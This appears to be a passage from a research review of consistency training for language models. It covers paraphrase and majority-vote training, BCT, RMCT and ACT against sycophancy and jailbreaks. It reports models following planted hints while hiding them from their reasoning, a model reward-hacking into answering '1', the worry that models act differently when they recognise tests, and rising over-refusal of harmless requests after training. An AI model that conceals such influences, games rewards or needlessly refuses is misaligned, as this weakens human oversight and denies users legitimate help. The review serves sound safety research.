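Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared mechanical scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with mechanical scoring and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between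 templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gives an extreme example of the scoring problem. When told to answer in JSON, a structured data format, with no other markup, Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85% of its responses with the marks that introduce a block of code. The scorer could read only 2.8% of the answers, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. The fault is real, because software that needed plain JSON would also have failed to read these responses, but the low score is weak evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions correctly.

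Judge models' verdicts can themselves depend on how the judges' instructions are worded, a problem that *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines. But Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a different judge, and human annotators largely agreed with the verdicts.

According to the human annotations, the model answered 73% of the questions either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence of robustness. But for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this was true of 48% of the questions. The average barely changes between templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but a user who asks a question once gets only one of those answers.

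In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in four fine-tuned models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example, so choosing a better template would not solve the problem.

Newer models appear less sensitive to rewording in some tests. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded an 18-item questionnaire for eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their average scores changed by only 0.15 scale points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in how four models resolved 262 reworded dilemmas. These results are also averages, so they could hide changes on individual items.

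Large failures still occur. On one legal classification task, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the benchmark's standard prompt, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt that left out the worked examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% of the cases right.

### Training with known answers

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune a model on many phrasings of each instruction, all paired with the same correct response. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this first in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, then added a second stage.

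In the first stage, a language model paraphrased each task instruction, and the researchers sampled ten versions for training. The inputs and target responses stayed the same, and the training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model responded to each input under the different phrasings and then graded its own responses. A response scored 0 if it was the wrong kind of answer, 1 if it was the right kind but incorrect, and 2 if it was correct. Suppose three phrasings of the question about Australia's capital produce "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Australia is a large country". Their grades are 2, 1 and 0. Training then pairs the correct response with each of the others and minimizes

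*L* = Σ max(0, *p*(worse) − *p*(better)) + λ · *L*(imitation),

where *p* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a response. If the model gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", the first term is positive and training narrows the gap. Once "Canberra" is at least as probable, that pair adds nothing. The second term is the usual supervised loss, with the highest-graded response as its target and λ as its weight.

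When the versions disagree, the reference answer determines which one training favours. Zhao and colleagues call the grades "self-rewards" because they come from the model itself, but the grading prompt includes the correct answer, so the method needs labelled data. Agreement rises because training pushes the responses to every phrasing towards the same correct answer, although the loss doesn't directly reward two responses for matching.

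The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. The consistency rate is the share of response pairs, across ten phrasings, that GPT-4 judged to be the same. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Consistency rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, original | 0.649 | 0.139 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.709 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 0.775 | 0.389 |
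| Both stages | 0.830 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 0.830 | 0.387 |

Most of the gain in ROUGE-1 came from ordinary fine-tuning, while the paraphrases and the second stage accounted for about two thirds of the gain in consistency. The second stage also depended on a good grader. When the original Vicuna-13B graded the responses instead of its fine-tuned version, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.413 before the second stage to 0.396 after it.

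### Training by majority vote

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that does not use correct answers. The method puts each question to the model in 4 to 15 templates and counts the answers. If more than half agree, that answer becomes the training target for every template. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question. Another term in the loss averages the model's probabilities under the templates that produced the majority answer most confidently, and pulls its probabilities under the other templates towards that average.

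They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. If seven of ten templates yield A, two yield B and one yields C, agreement is

(7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.49.

If training moves all ten to A, agreement becomes 1, whether or not A is correct.

Across 11 datasets, the method raised the agreement of Qwen2.5-3B by 11.6 points and its F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by 8.9 points. Training on the vote alone achieved nearly as much. An older method, which pulls the outputs for all templates together without a vote, slightly reduced agreement. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 also improved in 74 of 80 combinations.

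Sadrieh, by contrast, found that a loss penalizing differences between the model's output probabilities for different phrasings produced consistency on the training tasks but not on new ones. Sadrieh also found that different phrasings of the same example pushed 57% of parameters in opposite directions, and that averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Combining only the updates that agreed in direction nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. The two studies used different losses and measures, so they don't establish how well consistency training transfers in general.

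### Consistency as a general training objective

Pres and colleagues argue that paraphrase training is one case of a much broader objective. A developer specifies a relation *R* between prompts and a relation *S* that should then hold between the responses. The consistency score φ is

φ = −1 if *R* holds and *S* does not, and φ = 0 otherwise.

For paraphrases, *R* means that two prompts ask the same thing, and *S* means that the responses are equivalent. The same scheme covers sycophancy, where the prompts differ only in the user's stated view. If *R* instead means that two statements contradict each other, *S* can require opposite verdicts, so a model that calls "Canberra is Australia's capital" true must call "Sydney is Australia's capital" false.

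Developers can use φ to discard inconsistent responses as the model generates them, or to collect consistent responses for fine-tuning. They can also add φ to the reward in reinforcement learning. Pres and colleagues see an advantage in having one set of tools for faults that researchers now treat separately. They also hope that training on some relations will teach models to respect others, much as instruction tuning taught models to follow instructions in unfamiliar formats.

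An obvious objection is that choosing *R* and *S* is now the hard part. They reply that recognizing that two responses conflict is usually easier than writing the right response, and that language models can do much of the checking. They leave open when consistency turns into harmful rigidity. They also consider the more speculative worry that demanding consistency across very many situations could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it behave strategically when observed. They answer that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behavior should be easier to oversee.

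### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model that is consistently wrong still gets the best possible φ. Hejabi and colleagues saw this weakness on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their training raised Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 59% to 65% but lowered its F1 score from 35 to 30. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the same way but by less, and its majority answers were least reliable on WiC.

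Reinforcement learning can make the problem much worse, because each round of training changes the next majority vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for matching the majority of its own repeated answers to the same question. The model came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on competition mathematics, where nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start.

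Yet majority voting often works almost as well as training on correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation. All questions share the model's parameters, so at practical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Updates from wrong votes on different questions largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions. Wilson found this cancellation in five models, and the combined update pointed in nearly the same direction as one based on correct answers. The collapse to "1" fits this explanation, because the wrong votes in that case all favoured the same answer. Wilson's result concerns individual updates, and training on correct answers still gave better results.

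### Paraphrases that change the question

The other weak point is *R*. Suppose an automatic paraphraser turns "What is the capital of Australia?" into "What is Australia's main city?" Sydney is now a reasonable answer, but consistency training would still push the model towards Canberra, teaching it to ignore the difference between a capital and a main city.

Such errors are common enough to affect training. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) manually checked 50 paraphrased questions from each of three models. The share that kept the original meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B, so larger models did not always preserve meaning better. Zhao and colleagues report a precision of 93% to 95% for their paraphrasers. Even at 95%, if errors are independent, about 40% of sets of ten paraphrases will contain at least one that changes the meaning.

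Filtering out bad paraphrases helps. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had human annotators review 4,452 paraphrases and concluded that their quality was too uneven to use them unfiltered. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* had two judges check each rewritten dilemma and dropped it if either objected, which left 262 of the original 285. But filters that rely on language models may make the same mistakes as the paraphraser. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which measured how rewording shifts benchmark scores, used language models to check that the meaning stayed the same. Swapping those models for others changed the results only slightly, but the paper acknowledges that this agreement does not rule out a blind spot the models all share.

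## Training models to ignore a suggested answer, and whether they still mention it

Paraphrasing a question can accidentally change its meaning. Adding a user's opinion is less risky because a program can insert "I think the answer is B" without changing the question's wording. The developer must still choose which response the model should learn to give when the prompt includes the opinion. One early method took that response from existing labels. Later methods take it from the model's own behavior on the prompt without the opinion, which requires no labels but can teach a model to stop mentioning hints that still influence its answers.

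### Claims with known answers

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt contained no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user in the prompt claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

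To correct this, they built training prompts from 17 public datasets of labelled text. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can turn that into a true claim (that the text is positive) and a false one (that it is not). Each prompt introduces an invented user, such as a 69-year-old Stanford professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who agrees or disagrees with the claim. The prompt then asks whether the model agrees, and the dataset's label determines the target answer.

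In these data, the users' opinions are independent of the truth, so the best rule is to ignore them. However, the template describes every user as having a doctorate in linguistics and presents every claim as one about linguistics. A model trained on these data therefore also learns to disregard people who claim relevant expertise.

The method needs a correct label for every claim and a model that can already judge the claims correctly. Wei and colleagues removed the opinions from 100,000 prompts, checked each model's verdicts on the bare claims, and discarded the prompts it got wrong. They reasoned that if a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the training targets will seem to agree with the user on some prompts and disagree on others arbitrarily, and the model may learn to answer at random. One model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the false sums without this filter,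 but its accuracy was close to perfect with it.

After a short fine-tuning run, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all the false sums regardless of what the user said, although the new training data contained no arithmetic. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, came to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that its earlier answers were guesses, in which case the filter could not have identified what it could reliably answer.

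### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) removed the need for labels in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They worked with chain-of-thought responses, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Their method, BCT, has four steps:

1. Give the model a question without any cue, ask it to think step by step, and save its response.
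2. Add a cue to the same question that favours a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it sees the cued prompt.
4. Mix in ordinary instructions, with responses from the same model, so that it keeps its ability to follow them.

For the question about Australia, the saved response might explain that parliament moved to Canberra in 1927 and conclude with A. The training example then consists of the third user's prompt, including "I think the answer is B", followed by that explanation. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning,

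*L* = −Σ log *p*(saved response | cued prompt),

summed over the examples.

Nobody checks whether the saved response is right. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, BCT trains it to keep giving that answer even when a user suggests Canberra. Chua and colleagues see this as a strength because it lets them train on questions whose reasoning is hard to verify. They wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the suggestion, so they chose the suggested answer at random, which made it sometimes correct. A model trained only on wrong suggestions could learn to avoid whatever the user proposes.

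They used BCT to train GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 10,000 cued examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. Half the cued examples asked for reasoning and half for a direct answer. The only type of cue in training was a user suggesting an answer. GPT-4 reworded this suggestion in 64 ways, and its position in the prompt varied.

The tests used different datasets and added eight types of cue that were not in the training data. For most cues, Chua and colleagues measured how often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue, minus how often it chose that answer without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they counted how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts, to see what further fine-tuning without cues would do.

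| Cue in the test | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Conversation contains a planted wrong answer from the model | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Worked example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black squares mark the right options in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
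| Examples feature only good bets that won and bad bets that lost | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Options appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the held-out cues by 37%. The control achieved about a third of each reduction, so pairing cued prompts with clean responses doesn't account for all of BCT's effect. The control's share appears to depend on the model. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the control on two small open models, it achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue on Gemma-2-2B, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow cues more often.

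The variety of wordings also mattered. When Chua and colleagues trained with a single wording of the suggestion, the reduction on held-out cues was only 20%, perhaps because the model had partly learned a narrow rule about that wording.

BCT did little to reduce the influence of arguments for a wrong option. Chua and colleagues think this is because the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas the other cues draw it towards a particular answer. BCT also had almost no effect on the influence of option order. That influence doesn't come from any particular text in the prompt, and any list of options has some order, so BCT has no clean prompt to work from.

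The training also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. The average entropy of its answers to ten versions of a question, which measures how much the answers varied, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards. The control also scored 1.10. This counts against what Pres and colleagues hope, that training on one kind of consistency will produce others, at least for a model of this generation trained on a single type of cue.

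Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's fell to 61.1%. Scores on a general test of instruction following did not fall. But accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, so the model had also become less sensitive to text that mattered.

### Fixed responses and fresh ones

Google researchers later applied BCT to Gemini, and others have tried it on newer open models. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained three reasoning models with more than 14,000 pairs of prompts. Without this training, the models gave the wrong answer the user had suggested 15.4% of the time on average, and BCT reduced this to 11.2%. But it also lowered the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 percentage points on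 tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

They blame the fixed set of saved responses. A model that learns by imitating stored text may memorize its surface features, and it gets no correction on the responses it would write itself. In their alternative, the model being trained writes a new response to the cued prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and evaluates that response token by token. For each token, training reduces

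δ = log *p*(token | cued prompt, current model) − log *p*(token | clean prompt, original model).

If the current model starts to argue for Sydney because the user suggested it, the original model, whose prompt omits the suggestion, assigns those words a low probability. The difference δ is then large, and training makes the words less likely. This version reduced the rate of sycophantic answers to 8.1% and kept GPT-OSS-20B within about seven points of its original scores.

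### What the clean response leaves out

A response to a clean prompt never mentions a hint, because the prompt contains none. BCT therefore makes any sentence about the hint less probable. For example, it discourages "You suggested Sydney, but the capital is Canberra," even though this is accurate and many users would find it more helpful than "Canberra" alone. The token-by-token method of Han and colleagues should have the same effect, since a model is very unlikely to remark on a user's suggestion when the prompt contains no suggestion. They measured sycophancy only in final answers, so their results don't show whether this happens.

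The more serious problem arises when a hint still sways the model. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" because the user suggested it. If the reasoning includes "the user thinks it is Sydney", a reader can see what may have gone wrong. After BCT, the model may give the same answer but justify it by Sydney's size and importance. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They worry about it because developers read models' reasoning to detect other influences, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or a model's recognition that it is being tested.

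In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model trained with BCT, how inflation affects saving, and added "THE ANSWER IS C" to the question. Option C was that inflation forces households to save more, while the correct option was that it discourages saving. The model followed the suggestion and chose C, arguing that people may feel compelled to save more as their money loses value. Its reasoning did not mention the added sentence.

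In the original GPT-3.5 experiment, this drawback was hard to see because responses rarely mentioned the cue even without BCT. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had given the cued answer, and for most types of cue, none mentioned it. When the cue was a user's suggestion, 4% of responses mentioned it in the original model, 4% in the control and 0% after BCT. When it was an argument in the prompt, the shares were 4%, 14% and 6%.

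Chua and colleagues presented BCT as a way to make reasoning more faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. They consider an explanation faithful if it lets a reader predict the model's behavior on related prompts. If a model argues for Canberra on the clean prompt and for Sydney on the cued one, neither argument lets a reader predict the other answer. Making the two responses agree removes that contradiction. In a sample of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions, 27.2% contained internally coherent reasoning that justified a cued wrong answer, and BCT reduced the share to 15.1%. This reduction is useful because such reasoning is hard for a human reviewer to catch, but it does not help a reader with the responses that the cue still influences.

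Checking whether a model mentions the hint is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, a model considers whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it reasons that mercury's high viscosity would make the coin sink or stop it from moving freely, and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it reasons that mercury has a low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answers yes. The written steps may well have led the model to each answer. But a developer looking for undue influence couldn't tell from the second response alone that the professor's opinion changed the model's reasoning about viscosity.

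### Matching rates of answers

Imran and colleagues proposed RMCT, which compares how often a model gives the cued answer with and without the cue and places no direct constraint on the rest of the response. For each training question, the method samples many responses to the clean prompt and the same number to the cued prompt. A program sets *T* = 1 for a response that ends in the cued answer and *T* = 0 for any other. Let *p* be the share of cued-prompt responses that give the cued answer, and *q* the share on the clean prompt. Each response to the cued prompt then receives the reward

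*r* = −(*p* − *q*) × (*T* − *p*).

Suppose the model gives the user's answer in 40% of its responses to the cued prompt and in 5% of its responses to the clean one, a gap of 0.35. A response to the cued prompt that gives the user's answer receives −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and one that gives any other answer receives −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers the rate of the user's answer on the cued prompt from 40% towards 5%.

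At 5% the reward is zero for every response. If the rate falls to 2%, the sign reverses, and a response that gives the user's answer receives about +0.03. RMCT therefore also discourages a model from avoiding an answer just because the user favors it. The learning algorithm rescales rewards within each group of samples, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior.

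A response that says "You suggested Sydney, but the capital is Canberra" gets the same reward as one that says only "Canberra". The reward doesn't use the correct answer either, and when Gupta and colleagues tested RMCT on correct hints, those hints also lost influence.

The target *q* can come from a clean prompt, or it can be the average or lowest rate across a set of related prompts. Using related prompts in principle extends the method to influences that nobody can delete, such as the order of the options. Imran and colleagues tested only the clean-prompt version.

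### How often a swayed model mentions the cue

The researchers compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B. In the training cue, the user presented an argument for a wrong option as something they had read and asked the model not to be biased by it. The researchers then tested the models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, using this cue and five others, all of which pointed to wrong answers.

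The first measure was the share of questions on which adding the cue switched the model from another answer to the cued one. The second was how often the response mentioned the cue when the model switched. The table gives the changes relative to the untrained models.

| Measure | Model | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Both | Fell | Fell, but by less |
| Switches, held-out cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Fell by about as much |
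| Switches, held-out cues | GPT-OSS-20B | No significant change | Fell |
| Mentions, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | No significant fall |
| Mentions, trained cue | GPT-OSS-20B | Fell | Fell |
| Mentions, held-out cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | No significant fall |
| Mentions, held-out cues | GPT-OSS-20B | Fell | Rose |

The results for held-out cues are averages over the five types. BCT's poor average on GPT-OSS-20B came mainly from the only cue that involved an earlier exchange, a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn. This cue swayed the model more after training than before. To test whether fine-tuning alone had caused the drop in mentions, Imran and colleagues trained control models on pairs of identical clean prompts. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the original model, so the drop came from training on cued prompts with clean responses.

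Whether BCT leaves a human reviewer worse off depends on both how often a hint sways the model and how often the model mentions it. Suppose a hint sways the model on 40 questions out of 100 and the model mentions it in half of them, leaving 20 cases where the influence goes unmentioned. If BCT cuts the number of swayed answers to 10 and eliminates mentions, the reviewer misses only 10 cases. But if a different hint still sways the model on 40 questions after BCT and the mentions disappear, the unmentioned cases double to 40. GPT-OSS-20B came closer to this second situation on the held-out cues, since BCT made mentions rarer without significantly reducing switches. Developers also need the written reasoning most for new kinds of cue, because nobody has trained against them.

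RMCT did not fully preserve mentions, which became rarer for the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B. Imran and colleagues explain that the reward can discourage mentions indirectly if they tend to accompany the cued answer. In the example with rates of 40% and 5%, if 80% of the responses that discuss the user's argument adopt its answer, compared with 10% of the others, the average reward is −0.14 for responses that discuss the argument and about +0.11 for those that don't. Training would therefore make mentions less common even though the formula contains no term for them. When Imran and colleagues also trained on a second type of cue, mentions again fell under RMCT, though much less than under BCT.

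Other research also suggests that rewarding only final answers does not keep models open about what influenced their answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and inserted wrong hints only at test time. As training progressed, the models mentioned these hints less and less when they followed them. A modified training method did not make the models better at resisting the hints, but about 90% of the responses that followed a hint still showed indirect signs of it.

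A developer can also directly train a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced it, as Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Imran and colleagues note that RMCT could include an extra reward for mentioning a cue, but they did not test one.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The evidence for RMCT comes from two fairly small models and one family of multiple-choice tests. The questions were so hard that every version of the models scored between 10% and 18% on clean prompts, so chance could affect the results. Imran and colleagues sampled one response to each prompt, so some switches would have happened even if the cue had no influence. A model that picked one of five options at random each time would switch to the cued option on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions.

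Chance could also distort the rate of mentions. As training removes the cue's real influence, accidental switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and a model may have less reason to discuss the cue when its switch is accidental. This probably doesn't fully explain BCT's results. On Llama's held-out cues, RMCT reduced switches about as much as BCT did, but without a significant drop in mentions. On GPT-OSS-20B's held-out cues, BCT reduced mentions without significantly reducing switches.

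The measure of mentions is also lenient. It counts any text that would make no sense without the cue, even an indirect reference. A response that dismisses the user's argument in its first line and then reaches the same conclusion would count as mentioning it. Someone who did not already know the cue could easily miss some of these references. The measure therefore probably overstates how much a reviewer would notice, and BCT may have reduced practical oversight less than the drop in mentions implies.

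RMCT learns from far fewer questions than BCT but needs more computation. In preliminary tests, BCT required at least 2,000 examples to reduce switches significantly, while RMCT did so with 64. RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts for every question, or 16,384 in total, whereas BCT trained on 4,096 responses, half of them to ordinary instructions. RMCT therefore takes about four times as much computation, and the gap could widen for models that write long chains of reasoning.

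The RMCT paper also warns that a model may become consistent only on inputs that resemble its training data. The method is intended to stop models from behaving better when they recognize a test. A model could learn to treat test-like and ordinary prompts alike during consistency training and still behave differently with real users. It might even learn to recognize the paired training prompts and act consistently only when it sees them. For now, the paper recommends keeping a consistency-trained copy beside the deployed model and investigating cases where the two disagree.

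## Matching outputs and internal activations in Gemini and Gemma

In October 2025, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied BCT to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then one of Google's commercial models, and to four open models from its Gemma family. Their paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. They used both methods on harmful requests as well as on users' opinions, pairing clean prompts with cued ones in both cases. A model may refuse a harmful request when someone asks plainly, but comply when other text surrounds the same request. Consistency training is meant to make the model refuse the cued prompt too.

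### Why the model writes its own targets

Developers usually correct these faults by fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts and approved responses. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a set goes stale. Specification staleness occurs when the developer's guidelines change. For example, if a company decides that its model should refuse bluntly instead of apologizing at length, training on the stored apologies teaches the model the wrong style of refusal. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the stored responses, so a newer model gets worse by imitating them.

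With consistency training, the developer keeps the pairs of prompts and has the current model write new responses to the clean ones. In a post accompanying the paper, Irpan and colleagues point out that any change in how the model answers clean prompts then spreads to the altered prompts without separate rewriting. People still have to write the clean prompts, design the alterations and filter out clean prompts that the model handles badly. Without this filter, a model that complies with a plain harmful request would learn to comply with the altered version too.

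The experiments tested capability staleness by training some models on responses from older ones, but they did not test the protection against outdated guidelines, which follows from the design.

### How ACT works

ACT acts on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer and to which every layer adds its own contribution. For one pair of prompts, the loss is the average, over layers *l* and token positions *t*, of

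‖ *h*(θ, *t*, *l*, cued) − sg[ *h*(θ₀, *t*, *l*, clean) ] ‖².

Here *h* is the residual stream at that position and layer, θ is the model's current parameters, and θ₀ is its parameters before training. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the clean list were (1, 2) and the cued list (1.5, 1), this sum would be 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The sg means "stop-gradient", which keeps the clean activations fixed as a target so that training adjusts only the cued ones. ACT uses no responses, so it has no response text that could go stale.

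The positions *t* cover only the longest ending that the two prompts share. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is B" and then asks for the capital of Australia. The tokens from the question onwards appear in both prompts, so they have clean counterparts, but the tokens of the opinion don't. When Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, the model's behavior became erratic. Restricting the loss to the shared ending made training more stable. Leaving out any text before the opinion makes little difference, because each token in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the opinion can't influence what comes before it.

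If the opinion comes last, however, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. ACT then has very little shared text on which to match activations, but it still reduced harmful compliance for alterations of this kind.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could help in principle. They gave Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without this intervention, 86% when they replaced the activations at every layer and prompt position, and 65% when they replaced only those at layer 20.

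The 86% figure is close to the highest one could expect. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of these questions right without a hint. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance and avoid it 87% of the time. The test therefore shows that nearly all of the hint's influence passes through the prompt's activations. It doesn't show that training can teach a model to produce the clean activations by itself, and ACT only partly achieved this. After ACT training, the same model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, about as often as when the researchers replaced a single layer.

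### Results on users' suggestions

The training questions came from several public datasets, and in each cued prompt the user preferred a wrong answer. The tests used MMLU questions with wrong suggestions added. Besides ACT and BCT, Irpan and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. They also tried fine-tuning on the responses that GPT-3.5 wrote for the original BCT experiments. The table gives the share of wrong suggestions that each model avoided.

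| Model | Untrained | GPT-3.5 responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

On the three larger Gemma models, ACT and BCT did about equally well and clearly better than the alternatives, and neither reduced accuracy on clean questions. Gemini, the most capable model in the study, had less to gain. BCT raised its resistance to sycophancy by about three points. ACT was of no practical use against sycophancy in Gemini, since its 0.7-point improvement was within the margin of error and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%.

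The old responses did the most harm where the gap in ability between the model that wrote them and the model trained on them was widest. After training on GPT-3.5's responses, Gemini's accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often. DPO worked best on the smallest model and worst on Gemini, possibly because Gemini usually ignored the suggestion even before training, so the "rejected" response in many pairs was as good as the preferred one.

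Every suggestion in training and testing was wrong, so these scores can't distinguish a model that ignores users' suggestions from one that avoids them. Accuracy on clean questions can't either, because those questions contain no suggestions.

### Results on harmful requests

For the second set of experiments, the researchers started from a public collection of harmful instructions and made several altered versions of each. They kept the cases where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. For the stale-data baseline, they used responses from the previous generation of Google's models.

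They measured harmful compliance on two test sets, ClearHarm (1,068 prompts) and WildguardTest (2,040 prompts). To see whether the models had become too cautious, they used XSTest and part of WildJailbreak, two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows.

| Training | Harmful compliance, ClearHarm | Harmful compliance, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
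|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Averaged over each pair of test sets, the untrained model complied with 57.5% of the harmful requests and answered 93.8% of the harmless ones. BCT cut harmful compliance to 5.7%, but the model answered only 75.5% of the harmless requests. With ACT, the model complied with 38.1% of the harmful requests and answered 88.3% of the harmless ones. Training with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% harmful compliance and 75.7% of harmless requests answered, perhaps because the weight on the ACT loss was so small that BCT dominated.

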